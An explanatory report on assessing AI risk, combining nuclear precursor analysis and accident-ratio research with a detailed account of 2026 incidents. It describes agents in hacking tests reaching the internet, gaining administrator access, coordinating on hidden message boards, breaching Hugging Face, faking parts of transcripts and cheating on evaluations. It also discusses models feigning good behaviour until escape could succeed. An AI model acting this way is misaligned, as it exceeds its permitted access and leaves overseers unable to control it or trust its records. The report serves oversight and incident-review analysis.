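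A precursor is an event that could have led to reactor core damage if more had gone wrong. The programme's analysts measure how close each one came. If the event could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and any equipment that had also failed. If no such event occurred but safety equipment was out of order, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

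The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the cut-offs. An event generally counts as a precursor at a probability of one in a million, although the cut-off can be higher for events that start an accident. At one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 it is a "significant" precursor, which the regulator reports to Congress.

Plant operators must report certain events to the regulator, and an initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. For those that need detailed analysis, analysts change a risk model of the plant to reflect what failed. NRC (1999) describes this as mapping the failures onto accident sequences in the model. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator has a one-in-50 chance of failing, and if it does, there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody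 restores power in time. The conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500, so this would be a significant precursor even if the other generator worked.

One of the highest figures on the regulator's list, about 40%, is for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks around a wall seal started a fire that damaged the control cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators had to cool it with other pumps. The fire would not appear in a simple count of meltdowns, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that a single mistake could have made the improvised repairs fail.

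The list also includes a clear case of a small failure that foreshadowed a large one. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The programme puts the chance of core damage in that event at one in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The programme did not exist in 1977 and published its first major report in 1982, so its estimate for Davis-Besse was not available before the Three Mile Island accident.

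Adding up precursors can provide evidence that a clean record cannot. Suppose 50 reactors run for ten years without a meltdown, and analysts find 24 precursors in that period. The 500 reactor-years without a meltdown alone rule out, at 95% confidence, only a meltdown rate above about one in 167 per reactor-year.

| Precursors | Chance of core damage in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
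| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| All 24 | | 0.0132 |

Dividing 0.0132 by 500 gives about one in 38,000 per reactor-year. The worst event accounts for 76% of the total, and the 20 mildest for less than 2%. The real figures are similarly lopsided. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors at US plants between 2015 and 2024, two of which carried about 65% of the total risk. Treating every incident as equal would hide this concentration of risk.

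This kind of total is only as reliable as the risk models used to calculate it. If a model leaves out a route to core damage, analysts may give an event on that route a low score or screen it out. The NRC also uses the incidents to check the models, and one of the programme's stated aims is to provide a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that risk assessments predict.

### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

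Nuclear analysts select events by how close they came to one disaster. In many other workplaces, managers track all accidents and hope that reducing the small ones will prevent the large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich's 1931 book on industrial accidents. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* gives the book's ratio, in which 300 of every 330 accidents cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio against them.

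*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) summarises a long dispute over whether minor accidents warn of severe ones. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often come without any warning from smaller events. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have different causes, while others have found that the causes are much the same.

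Their own study covered more than 25,000 US mines from 2000 to 2012. They found that a mine's less severe incidents in one year were associated with a higher chance of a death at the same mine in the next. The link was generally stronger for more severe incidents, as Heinrich's triangle implies, but this pattern depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity. The study is good evidence that mines with many small accidents are more dangerous. It does not prove that preventing the small accidents would prevent the deaths, since poor management could cause both.

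Airlines show a different pattern. NEXTOR (1997), a group of American universities that studies aviation, compared major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Airlines with more incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (correlation −0.10). The correlation was −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents, so excluding minor events made the measure a worse guide to the risk of death. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per US domestic flight doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds.

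Fatal crashes are so rare that one crash can greatly change an airline's six-year record, so the negative correlations may be due to chance. It may also be that airlines that look harder for problems report more of them. Even so, if minor events strongly predicted fatal ones, the correlations should have been clearly positive.

The two results are compatible if small accidents predict large ones only when both come from the same hazard. A rockfall that injures one miner could have killed another, whereas a passenger who breaks an ankle in turbulence was probably never close to a crash. For AI, the question is therefore which catastrophes would come from the same hazards as the failures people can already observe.

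### Which AI catastrophes would leave warnings

An analyst can apply the nuclear method to AI if a risk model exists. In the invented water company, suppose an agent enters the pump controls and an operator disconnects it in time. Suppose also that, if left connected, the agent would have had a 10% chance of changing the chemical dose, the operators a 46% chance of missing the change with the alarm muted, and water tests a 5% chance of missing it too. The chance that the event would have ended in poisoned water is 0.1 × 0.46 × 0.05, or about 0.0023. A nuclear plant event with that chance of core damage would be a significant precursor. But nobody has good records of what agents do with access they shouldn't have, so the 10% figure would be largely guesswork.

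Large cyberattacks on infrastructure should have many precursors, because attackers often fail, defenders record many of their attempts, and a large attack uses many of the same steps as a small one. The exception is an attack through a flaw in software that thousands of utilities share, which could do damage at all of them at once with hardly any smaller incidents beforehand.

Biological attacks would leave fewer warnings, and AI could reduce them further. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds and the authorities discover one failed attempt in five. The chance that an attack succeeds before they discover a failed one is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 9%. If help from AI raises the success rate to one in three, that chance becomes 71%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a higher success rate makes an attack without warning more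 likely as long as the authorities discover at least some of the failures.

Loss of control is the most disputed case. Agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but how much can be learned from such incidents depends on why they happen. If agents exceed their permissions because they pursue tasks too persistently, developers should see more and worse failures of this kind as agents become more capable, which would be a useful warning. But if a model had aims its developers did not intend, and could predict that they would retrain it after a failed escape, its best strategy would be to behave well until escape was likely to work, so its record before then would look the same as a harmless model's.

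Slow manipulation of public opinion has no single disaster that an event could nearly cause, so a phase label suits it better than a precursor score. Experts could assign a phase label only if somebody recorded the cases.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving tests, and regulators knew whom to question. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues point out that programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could respond. Similarly, if anyone can download an AI model's weights, a near miss might show that the model is dangerous, but nobody could withdraw it.

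### How to find out

Researchers could repeat the mining study with companies that use AI agents, comparing each company's near misses per 1,000 tasks in one year with its serious incidents in the next. This would require near-miss reports, which Sidhu and colleagues say no widely adopted system collects for AI, and usage figures, which only the companies and their providers have. If companies with more near misses per task later had more serious incidents, regulators would have good reason to track the rate. If the relationship were flat or negative, as it was for the airlines, they would do better to investigate the most alarming events one at a time. The study would also have to separate the effect of better reporting from the effect of worse safety, because otherwise the companies that looked hardest for problems would appear less safe than they were.

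Risk modellers could also publish their accident sequences in advance and state which events would count as precursors. Analysts could then count how many real near misses followed one of those sequences. If 45 out of 50 did, the models would cover most of the ways things go wrong. If only ten did, any total risk estimate based on the models would be unreliable, however carefully the modellers had estimated each step. Analysts could also check the estimated probabilities of the early steps, which happen often enough to observe, but not the probability of the last step before a catastrophe.

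Incident records cannot reveal a model that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. Developers can test for this by giving the model what looks like a real chance to escape or deceive them. If the model takes the chance, they have strong evidence of danger, but if it doesn't, the result is reassuring only to the extent that they can show the model did not recognise the test.

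## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about both methods

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published a safety assessment of GPT-5.6, its newest model family. In the company's tests, the models could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. Two days later, OpenAI's own agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI and outside researchers investigated over the following weeks, so the company's advance assessments can be compared with a review of the failure.

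### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access and meant them to work alone. It had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

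Agents stuck on a task found they could leave messages for one another on a software service they all used. Some then reached the internet and went on to Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold material about the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report trace this behaviour to training runs in May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
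|---|---|---|
| Late May | Passed notes to one another and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during a hacking test | An alert led staff to the test and the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, and revoked it |
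| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | Staff had restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody noticed |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect them with Hugging Face, and disclose the breach |

OpenAI asked METR to review the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had not expected so many separate agents to be working together. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly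 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Most had already found the right flag by a shortcut. Some had read the test's public documentation, and the agents assumed in their written reasoning that a grader would fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

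### What OpenAI had assessed in advance

The assessment of 9 July was partly right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the models High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user intended, though it still did so rarely. The breach combined strong hacking skills with a disregard for the limits of a task. OpenAI had measured the two separately, and had looked for that disregard in coding work rather than in hacking tests.

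OpenAI had also modelled the path to harm. Its system card describes severe harm as the end of a chain of steps, with safeguards to stop an attacker who completes one step from going further. It assumes the attacker is misusing a released AI model. In the July test, nobody was misusing the model, and OpenAI had itself removed some of the safeguards to get an accurate measurement. The risk model may have been sound for the scenario it described, but it did not cover the test.

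To find out how dangerous a model can be, evaluators switch off its safeguards and give it plenty of time to reason. These conditions also make an agent more likely to break out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. A test of dangerous skills therefore needs its own risk assessment.

One warning sign had appeared in June. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated on some attempts, and discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it was measuring capability, not alignment, where alignment means how far a model behaves as its developers intend. Cheating distorts a capability score, but it was probably the most useful result for anyone assessing what the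 model might do unsupervised.

Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that had never been through a release assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU's Code of Practice and California's law, applies to released models. It also covers internal use, but only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The breach arguably fits that exception, but most of the framework's risk tiers for loss of control were still exploratory.

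OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers unreleased models once they reach the Critical level. But the company was running ExploitGym to learn how capable its models were, so it couldn't know which safeguards the test required until it had the results.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that even a High rating should have triggered protections against misbehaviour when a model does a lot of work inside the company. OpenAI argued in February that this rule applied only to models that can work independently for long periods, and that the model in question could not do so at the time. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied in July that the agents behind the breach clearly could.

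Several experts also told Nolan that the research model looked Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under one version of the definition, a Critical model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this. A month later, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to that definition.

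OpenAI could reply that hundreds of agents did this together, whereas the threshold concerns what a single model can do. Johnson pointed out that another version of the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the agents did. If people cannot agree on whether a model meets the threshold after it has attacked a company, they are unlikely to settle the question beforehand from test scores.

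A small test would probably have missed the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only one of them started the main board. If one agent in 20,000 would do this (an invented figure), a test with 100 agents would reveal the behaviour about once in 200 tries, while a run of 40,000 agents would have an 86% chance of including at least one such agent. Once a board exists, the behaviour spreads easily because other agents only have to find it, and more than 50 did so within a few hours.

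### What the reviews found

The reviewers worked backwards from the break-in and found causes that OpenAI's published assessments had not covered. OpenAI traced much of the conduct to training, where some tasks had rewarded agents for reaching answers in ways the company did not intend, which made them more likely to try such methods again. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to share work through an official tool.

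The choice of test also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so an assessor could probably have listed impossible tasks as a hazard in advance.

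OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. By 27 June, staff responding to the alert knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, and by 5 July, staff knew that agents had gained administrator access. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or what it meant. Nuclear analysts would have treated such events as precursors and asked how much further they could have gone. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

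The review has already led OpenAI to add a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions used in its public coding product cut the rate to less than 1% of what it had been. That may still not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running. A single agent was enough to start the message board that 1,200 agents used, and if the same reduction had applied there, about 12 would still have used it.

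OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors. They should therefore recognise that breach, but the next incident may look quite different.

### What the reviews could not establish

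OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company with seven questions to answer. They could look only at events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. Their remit also excluded checking OpenAI's own report. Their account of what the agents did is much better supported than anyone's account of why the agents did it, because the explanation based on training depends on data that only OpenAI has examined.

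Commenters on a forum post about METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI could remove material and decline to invite the investigators back. One asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But it acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

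The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They could not find out whether it would have behaved differently with solvable tasks or clearer instructions, or how many agents would have refused to take part. At least one did refuse. One of the forum commenters quoted its reasoning, in which it described another agent's activity as malicious and concluded that it should stay away.

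METR also had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. Even at a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

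The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of them, although the fakes it found were obvious and looked like experiments. Unlike air crash investigators, reviewers of agent incidents have to consider whether the system under investigation altered the record.

### The German wiki and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Other incidents suggest that parts of the combination were fairly common. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They made about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. Several OpenAI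 researchers also told METR that the models behind the breach had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports that three companies were affected. The cause was simpler than in OpenAI's incidents, where the agents had to get past barriers to reach the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to a mistake in setting up the tests, which left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

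Incident review is well suited to finding mistakes like this one. A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a company, but not that somebody has left the test environment open. Checking the isolation before each run would take little work, and the lesson would still apply after Anthropic replaced all three models.

Early public records are a poor source of lessons from these incidents. The OECD's automated incident monitor, in its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classed the breach as an incident because a malfunction had led directly to a cyberattack. That classification is reasonable, but the summary names only GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR later found was running about 5% of the agents.

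### Whether the companies had to report the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the European Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, but it is not clear that EU law required them to. TNW describes a narrow reading of the AI Act in which the duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider places a model on the market. Under that reading, a company would have no duty to report what an unreleased research model had done, even if the model had attacked another firm.

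Andrš (2026) disagrees, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. The question matters more as companies rely on unreleased models to do their research. If the Act does not cover these models, a developer could keep its most capable system in-house and avoid the duties that would apply to a weaker one it sold.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Two facts make a duty to report easier to defend in this case. First, GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and some of its agents copied private data from Hugging Face, so the case does not depend entirely on the unreleased model. Second, an outside victim suffered a serious security breach, which has its own deadline in the Code. Both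 arguments would be weaker if only the unreleased model had taken part and its agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

Nobody has shown that the agents in the wiki case stole anything or did measurable harm, so no deadline in the Code clearly applies. OpenAI filed a report anyway, though a Commission spokesperson would not tell reporters when. It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

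The wiki incident was worth reporting even though it caused no harm, because it showed months before the July breach that OpenAI's agents would find ways to communicate without permission. If the AI Office had known, it could have asked OpenAI before the hacking tests began what it was doing about this behavior.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests when it discovered the breach, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Its monitoring had concentrated on its internal coding agents and largest training runs. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

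The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have needed a good reason.

OpenAI wants its revised Preparedness Framework to combine safeguards for training and release, and has promised to involve outside organisations. TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. After the wiki incident, OpenAI promised a separate framework for disclosing such events.

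According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to go further by logging all such incidents and investigating the root causes of the most serious ones, including how training and working conditions produced the behaviour. It would prefer that independent researchers investigate, or at least review the results.

When the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it opened other channels for information besides the one for whistleblowers. Help Net Security describes one for companies that build products on a provider's models. Anyone can use a separate, general complaints tool, but it does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers. Neither Hugging Face nor the researchers who found the wiki could therefore use it to complain about how OpenAI had assessed its models. Yet Hugging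 Face had detected and disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

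## Can assessing one model at a time capture harm that spreads between systems?

OpenAI ran all the agents behind the July breach, so it could stop them, read their logs and change their training. For some harms, no single company has that control, because they may come from many companies' systems acting on one another or from small effects that add up over years. Critics argue that assessing one model and reviewing one incident can both miss these harms.

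### Harm that builds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy or permanently cripple civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event with one main cause, such as a superintelligent machine pursuing the wrong goal. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

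Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and governments can't cooperate on a response. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. This is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

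Assessing one model at a time can miss risk that builds up across systems, even when every assessment is accurate. Suppose 20 AI products each raise the yearly chance of a major blackout by 3% of its current value. A provider that found its product had raised the chance from 1% to 1.03% would probably ignore the increase. But 1.03 to the 20th power is about 1.8, so together the products would raise the chance from 1% to about 1.8%.

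Risk modellers accept part of this criticism. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market. Their formula depends on counting attempts, and a slow loss of trust doesn't involve attempts that could be counted.

Others object that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, so regulators should monitor how effects combine and look for early signs of instability. But she leaves open how to recognise those signs or where to set the thresholds, so regulators don't yet know when to act.

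Incident review has a similar weakness, according to Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They say the European Commission's draft guide to reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems assumes that one system causes each incident through a single event. In Germany's fuel market, however, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Automated trading systems also reacted to one another in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

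The AI Act is broader than this criticism suggests, because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But to report such harm, a fuel retailer would have to notice that its own algorithm was part of a problem even though it was working as intended. Higher fuel prices also don't clearly fit any of the four outcomes in the definition, so the German case might not be reportable even with a better guide. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want users and researchers to be able to report incidents too, which makes sense when no single company can see the whole pattern.

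### What capable agents do together

Researchers can study some of these interactions in the laboratory. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group of people with a team of separate agents, one for each person. It used 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Each request was within the models' abilities, so testing one agent on one request would have revealed no problem.

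The separate agents did worse in every setting, even when they could send one another messages. In three of the settings, the researchers scored the results against the best possible outcome or counted the patients whom the agents had booked correctly. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, after the researchers' fix |
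|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |

With the computing budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, as teams grew from four agents to 16. Agents running on OpenAI's models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, shut down or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a regulator who looked only at the group's result might approve of behaviour that users would resent.

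In the fourth setting, agents placed a shared food order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as only a side dish. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached it before it committed in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers then reran the cases in which Opus 5 agents had failed. When they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with about 46% in a plain rerun.

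The fixes were simple and included clearer instructions, an agent to lead the others, and this check on messages. But each needs someone with authority over the whole system, and there may be no such person when agents belonging to strangers interact. Using one agent for everyone wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because any flaw in it would affect the whole group. The harms in the experiment were small, and the researchers designed the scenarios to create competition. The experiment is good evidence that capable agents can fail as a group, but weak evidence about how often that would cause large-scale harm.

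Agents can also do badly because they all make the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had a job to run on one of two services. Service A had room for six jobs and service B for two, though the agents didn't know this. When all nine saw evidence that A was working again and chose it, they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each had picked A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 on average, and a coordinator could have completed eight. This could happen on a larger scale if thousands of firms use the same model to make similar decisions.

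### Starting from the whole system

Safety engineers have a method for finding harmful interactions in advance. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate it in *STPA Handbook* with a case from Washington state's ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the cars, and nobody could drive them off at the other end. The devices, cars and ferries had all worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a part that might fail would probably have missed the danger. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that good benchmark scores are necessary but do not show that the system around a model is safe.

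System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask who or what controls each part of a system, what information the controller gets, and how its actions could lead to harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send email. In its example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment.

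An analyst could have found this danger in four steps:

1. **Decide which losses to prevent.** The user values privacy, and the colleagues want to hear about changes promptly. The losses are therefore a leak of private information and a late or missing notice.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The user instructs the agent, which controls the calendar and the email account. The diagram shows that private details from the calendar go to the same agent that writes to colleagues.
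3. **Look for unsafe actions.** The analyst takes each action in turn, such as sending an email, and asks how it could cause a loss.
4. **Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** The agent read the appointment's title to find the clash, and nothing marked the title as private. Every tool worked correctly.

For the third step, Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of unsafe action, which apply to the calendar agent like this:

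| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take an action that safety requires | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| The controller takes an unsafe action | The agent emails colleagues about the medical appointment |
| The action comes too early or too late | The email arrives after people have gone to the original meeting |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent emails half the people invited, then stops |

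Doshi and colleagues turn the results into two rules. An email must not contain details that should be kept from its recipient, and the agent must email everyone invited immediately after each change. They want separate software to enforce the rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. They have not yet built this software, but they checked a simplified model of it with a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program found leaks without the rules but none with them.

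Suppose a colleague has a calendar agent too. The first agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m., which clashes with something in the colleague's calendar, so the second agent moves it back to noon, and so on. Both agents follow both rules, and everyone gets dozens of emails. Testing either agent alone would miss this, but a diagram of both shows that nobody has the authority to settle the time. Leveson and Thomas give air traffic control as a solution to the same kind of problem. If every airline chose its own schedule, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 p.m.

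STPA's leading advocates report that in every comparison so far, it found all the dangers that older methods found and others besides, at a lower cost. Independent AI researchers have been more cautious. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI developer. One danger they found was that staff might shut the agent down too late because of a delayed alert or a slow approval process. They accept that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different dangers. They also declined to estimate likelihoods, because only the developers have the necessary data. A company can therefore use STPA to find what to fix, but not to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

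### One shock, many firms

Financial supervisors can also study a whole system with stress tests. They describe a shock, such as a deep recession, and estimate how much each bank would lose. A system-wide test adds the effects of the banks' reactions on one another.

Suppose each of ten banks can afford to lose €12 billion, and a shock costs each of them €8 billion. To raise cash, each sells €20 billion of bonds and keeps €180 billion. If only one bank sold, bond prices would fall by 0.25% and it would lose another €0.45 billion on the bonds it kept. If all ten sell, prices fall by 2.5% and each loses another €4.5 billion. Each bank's total loss is then €12.5 billion, which is more than it can afford, although a test of one bank at a time would have shown a loss of only €8.45 billion.

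A similar test for AI could start with the failure of a widely used model. Suppose 100 firms rely on one provider, and each plans to switch to the same competitor in an emergency. Each plan would work on its own, but if the competitor has spare capacity for only 30 firms, the other 70 would have no model when they all switch at once.

Shared suppliers have already caused failures of this kind. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports that an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, knocked several companies, including Lloyds Banking Group, offline in October 2025. In January, a committee of British MPs called for stress tests specific to AI.

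In April, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied to the MPs in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) and agreed that such tests are valuable. The Bank was already analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing, and was working on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets. It wanted to know when such agents would all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse, much as the nine agents had all chosen the same service. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly.

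### Who would act on the result

Assessing one model has a practical advantage over all these proposals, because the provider is responsible for the result and has to decide whether to go ahead with the model. Murray and colleagues choose their scenarios with this kind of decision in mind. If a stress test showed that 70 firms would be left without a model, it would be much less clear who should do what, since the model works and each firm's plan is reasonable. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw a system's boundary around the parts its designers can control, which is hard to apply to an economy that nobody designed.

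A developer can find some of the harm that spreads between systems by testing groups of its own agents before release. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents. Most academic researchers can't afford to do this often, but a leading developer can. These tests would still not show how the developer's agents behave with a competitor's agents.

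Finance is the easiest place to start an economy-wide test, because its supervisors already run system-wide exercises and can require firms to take part. The EU's AI Office can demand information from model providers, but it is short of staff and has no similar experience of testing hospitals or water companies. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, with central oversight of the most advanced models. This would make good use of what each regulator knows, but the regulators would have to pool their data, since a hospital regulator can't see that banks depend on the same model as hospitals.

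To capture harm that spreads between systems, assessors would need to know which organisations use which models, for what tasks, and what each would do if its model failed. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms about AI only every two years. If the recent pace continues, the length of task that AI can complete will grow about a hundredfold between surveys. Providers could list their customers by sector much sooner, but the lists would leave out firms that run freely downloadable models themselves.

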